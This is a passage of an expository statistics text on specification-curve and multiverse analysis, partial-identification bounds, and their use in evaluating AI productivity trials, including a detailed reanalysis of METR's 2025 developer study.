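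Resampling can also correct for models that produce too many false positives. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, simulated an outcome with no true effect and ran five Poisson regressions, a standard model for counts, on data that violated the model's assumptions. Each regression falsely rejected the hypothesis of no effect more than 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The joint tests, which used a bootstrap, did so 5% of the time or slightly more.

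### Hurricanes and résumés

The 1,728 hurricane specifications come from a dispute over a 2014 article by Kiju Jung and colleagues, who reported that hurricanes with more feminine names killed more people. They attributed this to people finding such storms less threatening and taking fewer precautions. They analyzed 92 Atlantic hurricanes after excluding the two deadliest, Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416). Four critical letters followed in the same journal, and the critics disagreed about what was wrong. Some objected to the treatment of outliers, one wanted to add an interaction to the regression, and another wanted to remove property damage from it.

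Simonsohn and colleagues built their grid from seven choices, as Linde and colleagues list them:

- how many of the deadliest storms to drop (three options);
- how many of the most damaging storms to drop (four);
- how to measure the femininity of a name (two);
- which regression model to use (two);
- whether to measure damage in dollars or on a logarithmic scale (two);
- whether a name's effect depends on the storm's severity, and how to measure severity (six);
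- how to control for the year (three).

The estimates ranged from about 1 fewer death to 12 more for a feminine name. For the joint tests, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the storms 500 times and reran the entire grid each time. They applied the same method, with 90 specifications, to a field experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had sent employers fictitious résumés under randomly assigned names. The 2015 working paper gives these results:

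| Finding | Median effect | Estimates with the predicted sign | Estimates with the predicted sign and p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1.63 deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) |
| Applicants with distinctively Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 percentage points (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
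| Applicants with distinctively Black names gain less from a better résumé | 2.0 percentage points (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) |

The p-values in the table are for the joint tests. Nearly 99% of the hurricane estimates have the predicted sign, but shuffling the names often produces as much agreement. Of the 500 shuffled data sets, 425 had at least 37 significant results, which gives the p-value of 0.85. The finding on callbacks is much stronger, but the test based on signs still gives only p = 0.125, because similar specifications tend to agree whether or not there is an effect.

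The résumé-quality finding is significant when tested with the median, but not with either of the other statistics. Simonsohn and colleagues describe the finding as weak. Because the result depends on the test statistic, the analyst should choose it in advance, like any other part of the analysis. The published version of the method drops the sign test. According to the tutorial *Specification Curve Analysis*, it uses the median effect, the share of estimates that are significant in the predicted direction, and the average Z-value, which measures how far each estimate is from zero relative to its uncertainty.

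With the hurricane curve, readers could judge the claim without deciding which critic was right. Even with the original set of storms and the original treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect nonsignificant. A motivated analyst could just as easily have misled readers in the opposite direction by picking one of the 24 specifications with a negative estimate.

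The grid left out one important choice, which storms to include. Simonsohn and colleagues kept to the original list of hurricanes, although adding named tropical storms would have more than doubled the sample. *Which Data to Meta-Analyze, and How?* (2022) reports that a later replication by Smith, using much broader data, also found no support for the claim. The reanalysis alone could not have shown that the result would hold in broader data. A specification curve for an uplift trial is likewise limited to the participants, tasks and model version in that trial.

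### Which specifications show an effect?

A specification-curve test evaluates all the specifications jointly. If it rejects the hypothesis of no effect, the analyst can conclude that at least one specification has a nonzero effect, but not which one. Singling out the specifications with the smallest p-values brings back the problem of choosing an analysis after seeing the results.

*Post-selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)* (Girardi, Vesely and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to make that choice without raising the false-positive rate. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (Vesely and Andreella, 2026) explains that the method can determine whether any specification shows an effect, at least how many do, and which ones.

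The main addition is the adjusted p-values used to answer the last question. They are easiest to explain with reassigned labels, although PIMA instead randomly flips the signs of each observation's contribution to the test. Suppose the invented trial's 12% estimate has an ordinary p-value of 0.02. For each reassignment, the analyst records the strongest result among all eight specifications. The adjusted p-value is the share of reassignments in which this result is at least as strong as the 12% estimate. It would stay at 0.02 if the eight specifications were copies of one another and rise to about 0.15 if they were independent. For overlapping specifications, it usually falls in between, so the correction is less severe than one that ignores the overlap.

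An analyst who reports the 12% estimate with its adjusted p-value can admit to having picked it from eight specifications. The lower bound on the number of specifications with an effect allows the analyst to say, "At least five of these eight show an effect, with 95% confidence." A count of five significant results would not support that claim by itself.

PIMA assumes independent observations, which rules out many uplift trials because tasks by the same programmer tend to resemble one another. Vesely and Andreella's extension, PIMAX, first estimates the effect of interest separately within each cluster, such as each programmer, and then tests those estimates together. The analyst doesn't have to specify exactly how tasks by the same person are related, and so avoids the false positives that a wrong specification can produce. But PIMAX's control of false positives is asymptotic, becoming exact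 only as the number of clusters grows, so it is only approximate in a trial with a dozen programmers, however many tasks they complete.

None of these corrections can fix a badly chosen specification. If an analyst adjusts for a collider, PIMA may correctly show that the resulting coefficient isn't zero, even though AI had no effect. Adding pointless specifications also does harm, because it tends to make the adjusted p-values larger.

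### Reflection, persuasion or inference

Rohrer and colleagues distinguish three uses of multiverse analysis. It can be a tool for reflection and critique, a way to persuade readers, or a serious attempt to answer a research question. The same set of specifications may suit one use and not another.

The 2016 multiverse analysis of fertility, religion and politics was mostly a critique, meant to show that the original researchers could easily have reported a different result. For that purpose, it makes sense to include any analysis they might plausibly have run, even one with a slightly different estimand. A critic of a vendor's productivity claim could do the same, provided they conclude only that the headline result depended on choices the vendor didn't disclose.

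Rohrer and two colleagues have also used a specification curve to persuade readers that birth order has little relation to narrow personality traits, such as willingness to take risks. For almost all the traits, the great majority of specifications showed no significant difference, and readers could see which specifications someone would have to pick to claim otherwise. This approach works only when the results are fairly uniform and readers accept the list of specifications. Researchers can also report selectively by leaving out a multiverse that doesn't support their claim. An AI developer would be using the method this way if it ran a multiverse to show that a model gives no dangerous uplift.

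Inference is the most ambitious use, and the one Rohrer and colleagues doubt most. Researchers may run every combination of covariates to avoid committing to a causal model, but without one they can't say which combinations are justified. Rohrer and colleagues conclude that the multiverse is valuable but "urge against taking it too seriously".

Simonsohn and colleagues are more optimistic, although they agree that experts will draw up different lists of specifications and that no algorithm can settle which is right. They think a specification curve separates two kinds of disagreement. Researchers may disagree about which analyses are valid, which calls for better theory, or they may have reported different results from lists that largely overlap. Publishing the full curve removes the second kind. A whole family of analyses is also harder to tamper with unnoticed than a single one.

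Inference is better justified in a randomized uplift trial than in most of the observational studies behind this debate, because random assignment provides a valid basis for the joint test and the analyst doesn't need a long list of controls to deal with confounding. Still, a small joint p-value is only evidence against the hypothesis that AI had no effect on anyone in the trial. It doesn't show that the effect is large or that it would appear elsewhere.

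The distinction between these uses matters more now that AI agents can run the analyses. Jessica Hullman, in the blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, points out that an agent can already generate a multiverse from a paper with almost no effort from the user. She sees no reason to expect researchers to agree more easily on a multiverse than on a single analysis. If reviewers routinely receive hundreds of alternative results, they will need to know how to interpret them.

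### Shares and weights

Rohrer and colleagues warn that a share of specifications is not a probability, so six positive estimates out of eight don't make it 75% likely that AI saves time in the invented trial. Duplicates can also distort the summaries. If a second record of elapsed time gave the same four estimates as the first, including it would raise the share of positive estimates from 75% to 83% and the median from 6% to 8%.

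One reply is to treat any estimate from a justified specification as a possible answer, however rarely it occurs. Rohrer and colleagues take this reading from a 2022 survey of multiverse plots by Brian Hall and colleagues. The invented trial would then support anything from −2% to 12%, before allowing for sampling error. Duplicates no longer matter, but a single unjustified specification can set either end of the range, as in Leamer's extreme bounds analysis. Rohrer and colleagues also doubt that many authors or readers will be satisfied with such a cautious conclusion.

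The joint test compares the share of specifications that have the same sign with what chance would produce. In the hurricane study, that share was almost 99%, with a p-value of 0.156, meaning that chance alone would produce a share at least that high about 16% of the time. The p-value isn't the probability that the claim is true, but it does keep readers from being too impressed by agreement among nearly identical specifications.

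Weighting every specification equally also creates a problem, because analyses with more variants get more influence. Analysts can assign other weights, and the software package described in *Introducing RobustiPy* (Valdenegro Ibarra, Yan and colleagues, 2025) plots both weighted and unweighted estimates. Weights based on expert judgment are easier to defend than weights based on model fit, provided the experts set them before seeing the results.

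Weighting cannot remove a large disagreement, though. With equal weights, the mean time saved in the invented trial is about 5.4%. Giving active time 80% of the weight lowers it to 2.9%, and giving elapsed time 80% raises it to 7.9%. The result depends almost entirely on the weights, and no statistical procedure can determine them for a reader who cares about only one measure.

Saraceno and Calcagnì give a simulated example in which the average is clearly the wrong number to report. They generated 500 observations with a true difference of −0.45 between two groups and analyzed them with eight specifications. The four that assumed a straight-line relationship with a covariate gave estimates of about −0.6, and the four that allowed a curve gave about −0.44. The equally weighted average was −0.52, which no specification produced. The simulated relationship was curved, so the specifications that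 allowed a curve came close to the true difference. An analyst with real data wouldn't know the relationship was curved, but could see from the two clusters of estimates which assumption to investigate.

Reading the results by analytic choice is therefore the better default. Linde and colleagues call this the specification-centric approach, while an estimate-centric approach looks only at the distribution of the estimates. They cite a review by Martin Modrák in which about a quarter of multiverse analyses leaned toward the estimate-centric approach. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) shows how much the difference can matter. It sorts the specifications in three well-known multiverses by the causal assumptions that would justify them. In one multiverse, the finding still looked fragile among the justified specifications. In another, the instability came from specifications that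 none of the stated assumptions justified. In the third, a finding that had seemed fragile no longer did, although the estimates hadn't changed.

For the invented trial, an analyst reading by choice would report an average saving of 9.5% in elapsed time and 1.25% in active time, each with its own range and joint test. The analyst would also report that adjusting for earlier speed changes the sign of the active-time estimate. The adjusted estimates of −1% and −2% are more credible than the unadjusted 3% and 5%, because the AI arm probably started out with faster programmers.

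## Worked example: METR's trial of experienced developers

METR's early-2025 trial makes a good test case because the researchers reported many robustness checks and later released data on every task. The estimated effect is a slowdown in all the main checks. Its statistical significance is more fragile and depends partly on how the analyst accounts for having only 16 developers.

### From coin flips to 19%

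Becker and colleagues recruited 16 people who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to do work they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and asked them to split it into tasks of two hours or less where possible. Each task then went through four steps:

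1. The developer forecast how long the task would take with AI and how long without.
2. METR flipped a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI. (It randomized 25 early tasks in blocks instead.)
3. The developer did the task, submitted the code for review by another developer, and made any changes the reviewer asked for.
4. The developer reported the active working time before and after the review, and usually supplied a screen recording.

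The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Their main AI tool was Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They didn't have to use AI when it was allowed, and they never prompted a model in about 16% of the 44 labeled recordings of AI-allowed tasks. In 3 of 54 recordings from the control arm, they used AI against the rules. The trial therefore estimates the effect of being allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025, which are far behind today's.

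To estimate that effect, Becker and colleagues fitted a regression to the logarithm of each task's time:

log *T*ᵢ = α + β·AIᵢ + δ·log *F*ᵢ + εᵢ

Here *T*ᵢ is the time that task *i* took, AIᵢ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, *F*ᵢ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and εᵢ is the variation the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β is the average difference in log time between AI and non-AI tasks with the same forecast. Its estimate is about 0.172, and e^0.172 is 1.188, which is the 19% slowdown. Adjusting for the forecasts doesn't bias the estimate, because developers made them before the coin flip, and it improves precision, because forecasts and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6.

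The developers, by contrast, forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a 39% cut, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

These percentages use different kinds of average. The 24% forecast compares total hours, the 20% is an average of the developers' overall guesses, and the 19% slowdown describes a typical task. These differences are far too small to explain the gap between the developers' estimates and the measured slowdown. In total hours, the developers forecast a 24% saving, while the adjusted estimate is a 24% increase.

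For this reason, METR (2025) considered leading with the developers' misjudgment instead of the slowdown, which it called "less statistically robust". The developers thought they had saved 20% of their time, which is 22 percentage points away from even the low end of the slowdown's confidence interval (+2%).

### Three ways to average the time saved

Suppose someone could time the same three tasks both with and without AI:

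| Task | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an error message | 20 | 30 | 1.50 |
| Add a test | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Build a new feature | 240 | 180 | 0.75 |
| Total | 300 | 260 | |

There are three common ways to summarize these times:

- The *mean of ratios* is the ordinary average of the last column. It is 1.17, a 17% slowdown.
- The *geometric mean ratio* averages the logarithms of the ratios and converts the result back. It is the cube root of 1.50 × 1.25 × 0.75, or 1.12, a 12% slowdown.
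- The *ratio of means* divides the average time with AI by the average time without. It is 260/300, or 0.87, a 13% speedup.

AI slows down two of the three tasks but saves 40 minutes overall. The ratio of means weights each task by its time without AI, so the new feature gets 80% of the weight. The geometric mean ratio and the mean of ratios both count each task equally, but they can still give different results. If AI doubles the time for one task and halves it for another, the geometric mean ratio is 1, which is no change, and the mean of ratios is 1.25, which is a 25% slowdown.

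METR's data have only one time per task. That is enough to estimate the geometric mean ratio and the ratio of means, which need only a separate average from each arm. The mean of ratios requires the times with and without AI for the same task, so the data can only bound it.

Becker and colleagues define their target effect as a ratio of means, but their regression on log time estimates a geometric mean ratio. They note that the two agree if the unexplained variation in log time is unrelated to whether AI was allowed. Lijo found that this variation was slightly larger in the AI arm, with a standard deviation of 0.66 against 0.60. If times follow a lognormal distribution, the average time is e^(μ + σ²/2), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log time. The extra spread then multiplies the time ratio by e^((0.66² − 0.60²)/2), or about 1.04. That raises the 19% slowdown to about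 23%, close to the 24% that Lijo obtained by modeling average hours directly.

So the gap between METR's two adjusted estimates has a different source from the gap in the invented example, where AI helped only on the long task. Lijo tested whether AI's effect in the trial changed with forecast length and found an interaction of 0.06, with an interval of −0.11 to 0.23. This is little evidence of a difference between short and long tasks, but it does not rule one out.

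### METR's own checks

Becker and colleagues repeated their analysis in many ways. All the results below are slowdowns, but only some estimate the same quantity as the headline result.

| Analysis | Tasks included | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Headline regression | All 246 | 19% |
| Missing review times filled in to favor AI | All 246 | 14% |
| Missing review times filled in to count against AI | All 246 | 23% |
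| Ratio of average times, with no forecast adjustment | All 246 | 34% |
| Block-randomized tasks removed | 221 | 20% |
| Self-reported times, where screen recordings exist | Subset | 24% |
| Length of the screen recordings, same tasks | Subset | 25% |
| Developers who used similar editors in both arms | Subset | 24% |
| Developers who finished all their non-AI tasks | Subset | 42% |
| Developers who finished all their AI tasks | Subset | 21% |
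| Developers who finished every task | Subset | 21% |

The two estimates with filled-in review times are a stress test. Reviewers hadn't looked at 27 of the tasks by the end of the study, so nobody knew how long the final changes would have taken. For the headline estimate, Becker and colleagues filled in the average from the other tasks in the same arm, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. For the stress test, they assumed an hour for the tasks in one arm and zero for those in the other, then swapped the arms. (They pair the extra hour for AI tasks with the 14% figure, but adding time to AI tasks has to increase the slowdown, so the pairing must be reversed.) Neither assumption is plausible as a best guess, so it is reassuring that the estimate moved by only about five points.

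On the tasks with screen recordings, switching from self-reported to recorded time moved the estimated slowdown from 24% to 25%, so misreported hours probably don't explain it. Most of the difference between that 25% and the 19% headline estimate comes from the choice of tasks, so comparing those two figures wouldn't isolate the effect of misreporting.

The 42% figure is hard to interpret. Three developers had left a total of seven non-AI tasks unfinished, and Becker and colleagues worried that people might be skipping hard tasks when they couldn't use AI. Removing those three developers more than doubled the slowdown, to 42%. Removing everyone with an unfinished task in either arm brought it back to 21%. These estimates cover different groups of developers, selected by whether they left tasks unfinished, which was determined after randomization. With so few developers, removing two or three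 can also change the estimate a lot. Becker and colleagues warn that their study is too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups.

For the typical task across the full sample, the checks give a slowdown of 14% to 23%. The 34% estimate is for average hours and includes the chance difference in task length between the arms, while the 42% estimate covers 13 of the 16 developers. Summarizing the table as "a slowdown of 14% to 42%" would therefore be misleading.

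### One wrong survey answer

Inexperience with Cursor may have caused the slowdown, since only 44% of the developers had used it before. Becker and colleagues therefore grouped tasks by how many hours of Cursor experience the developer had at the time. They saw no clear trend over the first 50 hours. Beyond 50 hours, AI seemed to make developers about 25% faster.

Only one developer was in that group. After the paper appeared online, a second developer corrected their earlier answer, telling METR they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. This developer was slower with AI, and adding their tasks moved the estimate for the most experienced group from a speedup of about 25% to roughly zero. METR reported the correction in a footnote but left the original chart in place to treat all the developers' answers the same way.

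The correction doesn't affect the 19% slowdown, because the main regression doesn't use Cursor experience. But it removes most of the trial's evidence that long practice turns a slowdown into a speedup. A multiverse analysis would not have caught the problem, because every specification would have put the second developer in the wrong group based on the original survey answer.

### Only 16 developers

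Lijo's replication from October 2026 covers two summaries of time, each with and without the forecast adjustment. The intervals in the table allow for the small number of developers:

| Summary | Adjusted for forecasts | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean ratio | 18.8% (−0.2% to 41.6%) | 23.0% (0.8% to 50.0%) |
| Ratio of means | 24.0% (0.4% to 53.2%) | 33.7% (8.7% to 64.4%) |

The unadjusted estimates are higher because developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes for the tasks in the AI arm and 106 for the others. Part of the apparent slowdown comes from these longer tasks, so the fact that the unadjusted estimates also look more significant isn't a reason to prefer them.

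METR's published interval for the 18.8% estimate is +1.6% to +39.0% before rounding, while Lijo's just includes zero. Both analyses use the same data and produce the same estimate, and their intervals differ only because they treat the developers differently.

Tasks by the same developer aren't fully independent evidence about AI's effect. Some developers may use AI better than others, and more tasks from the same people won't show how a new developer would do. The number of tasks per developer also ranged from 2 to 28. Statisticians deal with this by *clustering*, which calculates uncertainty from the variation between developers instead of treating every task as a separate observation.

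Standard clustering methods work best with many clusters, and this trial had only 16, one per developer. Lijo used a *jackknife*, which repeats the analysis 16 times, leaving out a different developer each time. The more the estimate depends on who is left out, the wider the interval. The margin of error is 2.13 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, because 16 people give only a rough estimate of how much developers vary. The larger multiplier alone would lower the bottom of METR's interval from +1.6% to about +0.2%. A slightly larger standard error accounts for the rest of the drop.

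Lijo tested the alternatives on simulated trials in which 16 workers each did 15 tasks and AI's effect varied substantially between workers. The 95% interval contained the true value in 88% of trials when it was computed by resampling tasks, 91% by resampling workers, and 95% with the jackknife. With 60 workers, the figure rose to 94% for resampling workers but only 89% for resampling tasks, because resampling tasks doesn't account for the similarity between tasks done by the same worker.

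Becker and colleagues don't use clustering for their default intervals, but they report that clustering by developer gives similar results. (Lijo reproduced the published interval exactly with clustering.) They also point out that METR randomized tasks rather than developers, and didn't draw the developers at random from a larger group. In that situation, statistical theory doesn't necessarily call for clustering.

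The appropriate interval therefore depends on the estimand. METR's interval is reasonable for a claim about only these 16 developers, because the main source of chance is then which of their tasks were assigned AI. If the claim is about experienced open-source developers in general, the 16 are a sample and the jackknife interval is the better choice. Even that interval may be too narrow, because METR recruited through its own contacts and direct outreach, and people who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to join.

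### Why the direction is sturdier than the significance

The 19% estimate is about 2.2 standard errors above zero, and the usual threshold for significance is 1.96. An analysis choice could make the estimate nonsignificant by lowering it less than two percentage points or by increasing the standard error about 10%. It would have to lower the estimate by more than 19 points to reverse the direction.

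METR's stress test still gives a 14% slowdown, but with the same standard error, the interval around that estimate would run from about −3% to +33%, which includes zero.

If the true slowdown were exactly 19% and METR repeated the trial at the same size and noise level, the new estimate would show a slowdown about 98% of the time but would be statistically significant only about 58% of the time. Lijo calculates that a trial of this size needs a true effect of about 25% to reach significance 80% of the time.

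The agreement on direction is still weaker evidence than the number of checks suggests, because all the checks rely on the same random assignment. They give good reason to think that the direction doesn't depend on a questionable choice of regression, but they add almost no evidence that it isn't due to chance.

### Objections that no regression can settle

Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, criticized the trial's design because developers could do their tasks in any order after they knew which ones allowed AI. Someone who did the non-AI tasks while fresh and the AI tasks while tired would make AI look slower than it was. Practice with AI on one task could also speed up the next. Either way, a task's time would depend on how other tasks were assigned, which violates a basic assumption of the analysis.

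Becker and colleagues also raise the ordering problem. None of the developers reported prioritizing tasks in this way, but the researchers couldn't rule it out. The slowdown was similar when they excluded up to the first eight AI tasks for each developer. That makes an early learning effect less likely but doesn't address tiredness.

Recht would have preferred only the mean and standard deviation of the times in each arm, without a regression. That comparison gives the 34% slowdown, which ignores the imbalance in task length. Recht also made a more useful request, for a simple data file with the developer, condition and time for each task, so that others could run their own checks. METR has since released a more detailed file.

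The file doesn't contain work that never entered the study, so no specification can include it. METR stopped collecting tasks from three other developers, two because their projects had paused and one because of widespread cheating, and excluded all their work. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant's account, also describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

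### The grid that the data would allow

METR's checks mostly change one choice at a time. Lijo's four estimates vary two choices together but leave the others fixed. Nobody has tested, for example, whether a different way of filling in the missing review times matters more once the regression also allows for differences between developers.

The released data would support a larger grid. Reinhart (2025), in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, describes a version prepared for statistics students. It identifies each developer and gives both forecasts, the AI assignment, and the working time before and after review. For the effect on a typical task, a reasonable grid would have these choices:

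| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast adjustment | None; forecast without AI; forecast with AI; both | 4 |
| Differences between developers | Ignore them; give each developer a separate baseline | 2 |
| Missing review times | Average for the same arm; average for both arms; prediction from the forecast | 3 |
| Confidence interval | Independent tasks; clustered by developer; jackknife | 3 |

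That makes 24 estimates and, with the three types of interval, 72 specifications. A second grid of the same size would cover average hours, replacing the log regression with the method Lijo used, Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood, which models average time directly. A stricter analyst would drop the option of no forecast adjustment because it is less precise and leaves a known imbalance uncorrected. Each grid would then have 18 estimates and 54 specifications.

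Several other analyses are possible but would need their own curves. Reinhart suggests that students model only the time before review, which is a different outcome because it leaves out repairs. Reinhart also suggests letting AI's effect vary by developer, which can weight developers more equally and so may change which average the estimate describes. Adjusting for developers' familiarity with each type of task would exclude many tasks, because METR began asking about familiarity only halfway through the trial.

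The analyst would also have to work out which review times are missing. Becker and colleagues mention 27 unreviewed tasks, while Lijo found a recorded review time for all but 16. METR told developers to enter zero if nobody had reviewed their code, which may explain the mismatch. Some zeros may therefore mean "no changes needed" and others "not reviewed yet".

For a joint test, the analyst would have to recalculate the averages used to fill in missing review times after every shuffle of the AI labels. The analyst would also have to handle the 25 block-randomized tasks separately, but the variables Reinhart lists don't identify them.

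As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a grid. The existing checks suggest that all or nearly all of its estimates would be slowdowns. The share of estimates whose intervals exclude zero would depend largely on the type of interval, so a single overall share would not be very informative. Near the 19% estimate, for example, METR's published interval excludes zero and the jackknife interval includes it. It would be clearer to report the share separately for each type.

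The closest published work is *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a Bayesian reanalysis that treats METR's trial as one of many that researchers could have run with other developers, projects and tools. A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a *prior*, a description of what was plausible beforehand. Here the prior must specify how much AI's effect differs from one trial to another. The reanalysis varies this prior, using one that is deliberately vague and four based on how much results vary between trials in medicine and economics.

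For METR's own setting, the choice of prior hardly matters. The estimated slowdown is 18% or 19% under every prior, and the lower end of the interval stays just above zero. For the average effect across all such trials, the probability of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%, depending on the prior. The 95% interval for that average runs from −29% to +70% with the most informative prior and from −66% to +247% with the vague one. These intervals are so wide because a single trial contains no information about how much results differ between trials, so that information has to come from the prior.

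## Bounding the effect when data are missing or selected

Running more specifications doesn't show how much AI would have helped on work that developers kept out of a trial. If AI would have helped most on that work, all the specifications underestimate the overall uplift, and their agreement makes the error harder to notice.

The usual methods of filling gaps with predicted values assume that people with missing results would have done about as well as similar people with known results. Only the missing results could confirm that assumption. Partial identification bounds the effect without relying on it.

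### Worst-case bounds

Manski's simplest bounds assume the worst about every missing result and then the best. They are easiest to derive for a binary outcome. Suppose a company randomly assigns 100 programmers to an AI arm and 100 to a control arm, and records whether each produces a working program. In the AI arm, 90 people stay to the end and 54 of them (60%) succeed. In the control arm, 80 stay and 40 of them (50%) succeed. Judging only by those who stayed, AI seems to raise the success rate by 10 percentage points.

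The success rate for everyone in an arm is

*a*·*p* + (1 − *a*)·*q*

where *a* is the share who stayed, *p* is their success rate, and *q* is the unknown rate at which the others would have succeeded. Since *q* must be between 0 and 1, the arm's rate is between *a*·*p* and *a*·*p* + (1 − *a*). That gives 54% to 64% for the AI arm and 40% to 60% for the control arm. The effect of AI is therefore at least 54 − 60 = −6 points and at most 64 − 40 = +24 points. With subscripts 1 for AI and 0 for control, the general formulas are:

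- lowest effect: *a*₁*p*₁ − *a*₀*p*₀ − (1 − *a*₀)
- highest effect: *a*₁*p*₁ − *a*₀*p*₀ + (1 − *a*₁)

The distance between the upper and lower bounds is the sum of the two dropout rates, here 10% + 20% = 30 percentage points. A trial with 20,000 programmers and the same dropout rates would have bounds equally far apart.

According to *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020), analysts almost always fill in missing trial outcomes in the way least favorable to the treatment. This gives one end of the range of possible effects, and filling them in the most favorable way gives the other. The paper also warns about trials in which people ignore their assignment as well. If some of the control arm secretly use AI, these bounds still cover the effect of being offered AI, but not the effect of using it.

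Without random assignment, each person's result under the other condition must also be treated as missing, and the range of possible effects on a binary outcome is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 and gave them up because they were so conservative.

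*Partial Identification of Treatment Effects for Generalizability* (2016) applies the same reasoning to people who never entered the trial. Suppose only half of the company's programmers volunteer, and AI raises the volunteers' success rate by 10 points. The other half have no results with or without AI, so AI could change their success rate by anything from −100 to +100 points. The effect across the whole company is then between −45 and +55 points.

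Worst-case bounds also need an outcome with a known minimum and maximum. A pass rate has both, but working time has no maximum, so a single missing task could in principle have taken any number of hours.

### Trimming bounds

In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, David Lee (2008) developed narrower bounds that don't need a maximum. He used data from a randomized evaluation of Job Corps, a US training program for disadvantaged young people. Researchers can see wages only for people who have jobs, and the program affected who had a job, so comparing the wages of employed people in the two arms would compare different kinds of people. An uplift trial has the same problem if AI helps more people finish and the graders see only finished work. The AI arm's grades then include those of some weaker programmers who would otherwise have submitted nothing.

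Lee's solution is to estimate the effect only for people whose results would be available whichever arm they were in. *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (Kurisu, Okamoto and Otsu, 2026) calls them the always-observed group. The key assumption, *monotonicity*, is that the treatment affects the availability of results in only one direction. For example, this holds if AI access leads some people to submit work they otherwise wouldn't have but doesn't stop anyone from submitting.

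Under that assumption, everyone who submits in the control arm is always-observed. The people who submit in the AI arm are a mixture of always-observed people and people who submitted only because they had AI. Nobody can tell which is which, but their proportions are known. If *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the shares who submit with and without AI, the extra people make up (*s*₁ − *s*₀)/*s*₁ of the AI arm's submissions. The analyst then considers two extremes:

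1. The extra people have the lowest scores in the AI arm. Removing those scores and comparing the rest with the control arm gives the upper bound.
2. The extra people have the highest scores. Removing those gives the lower bound.

Suppose all ten people in an AI arm submit, with scores of 40, 50, 55, 60, 65, 65, 70, 75, 80 and 90, while eight of ten submit in the control arm and average 58. The AI arm's average is 65, which suggests an uplift of 7 points. The AI arm has two extra submissions, a fifth of its total. Dropping its two lowest scores raises its average to 70, and dropping its two highest lowers it to 60. The uplift for the always-observed group, the people who would submit in either arm, is therefore between 2 and 12 points.

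Trimming bounds can be much narrower than worst-case bounds. Four years after the start of the Job Corps evaluation, more than 40% of participants had no job and so no wage. Worst-case bounds put the program's effect on wages between roughly −75% and +80%. The trimming bounds, with sampling error added, ruled out effects below −3.7% or above +11.2%. At week 90, the trimming bounds were 4.2% to 4.3%, even though about 54% of wages were missing. The bounds can be this narrow when the arms have similar shares of missing results, because the difference between those shares determines how much to trim.

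Monotonicity is a substantial assumption, and Lee points out that it can't be tested with data on the treatment, the outcomes and who is missing. In an uplift trial, it would fail if AI helped beginners finish but frustrated a few experts so much that they quit. This could happen even with equal dropout rates, because AI could lead ten people to finish and ten others to quit. Lee describes a version by Zhang and Rubin that doesn't require monotonicity, but it works only if the shares of results observed in the two arms add up to more than 100%. Kurisu and colleagues list newer extensions that relax monotonicity or allow for people who ignore their assignment.

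Worst-case bounds suit a claim about everyone randomized, when the outcome has a known minimum and maximum and few results are missing. They would be the natural choice for dropout in a biology trial scored pass or fail. Trimming bounds suit outcomes such as hours or grades with a wide range, or trials with heavy dropout, provided readers accept monotonicity and care about the always-observed group. Trimming can't help with people or tasks that left before randomization, because both arms lose them equally, leaving no difference to trim.

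### A workplace experiment with missing documents

In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) used trimming bounds in an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. All of them had Microsoft Copilot, so the experiment measured the effect of different ways of using AI, not the uplift from having it.

For the first task, pairs of employees had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI. Half the pairs could work however they liked. The other half had to follow a protocol in which they discussed the plan in a video call and then had Copilot write a draft from the transcript. Of the 97 pairs who could work freely, 93 produced a document, compared with 71 of the 97 pairs assigned the protocol. An AI grader scored the documents out of 22, and the protocol pairs averaged 4.96 points less.

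That difference could be misleading if the 26 protocol pairs without a document were unusually strong or weak. The control arm had more documents, so Farach and colleagues trimmed 23.7% of its scores, which gave bounds of −7.01 and −3.34. Adding sampling error to both ends widened the range to −8.70 to −1.62. The missing documents therefore can't fully explain the lower scores, provided the protocol never helped a pair finish that would otherwise have failed.

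In the second task, employees worked individually to write a response to concerns about AI. Those in the treatment arm had first received training that presented AI as a "thought partner". Only 123 of 194 people in the control arm and 87 of 194 in the treatment arm submitted anything. The trimming bounds on the treatment effect on the average score were −1.58 and +1.90 points out of 20, so the effect could be positive or negative.

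More than two thirds of these documents had a perfect score, so Farach and colleagues also compared the shares of perfect scores. The share was 77% (67 of 87) with the training and 62% (76 of 123) without, a statistically significant difference. Trimming removes 36 people from the control arm. If all 36 had perfect scores, the control share would fall to 46% (40 of 87), and the training's effect would be +31 percentage points. If none did, the control share would rise to 87% (76 of 87), and the effect would be −10 percentage points.

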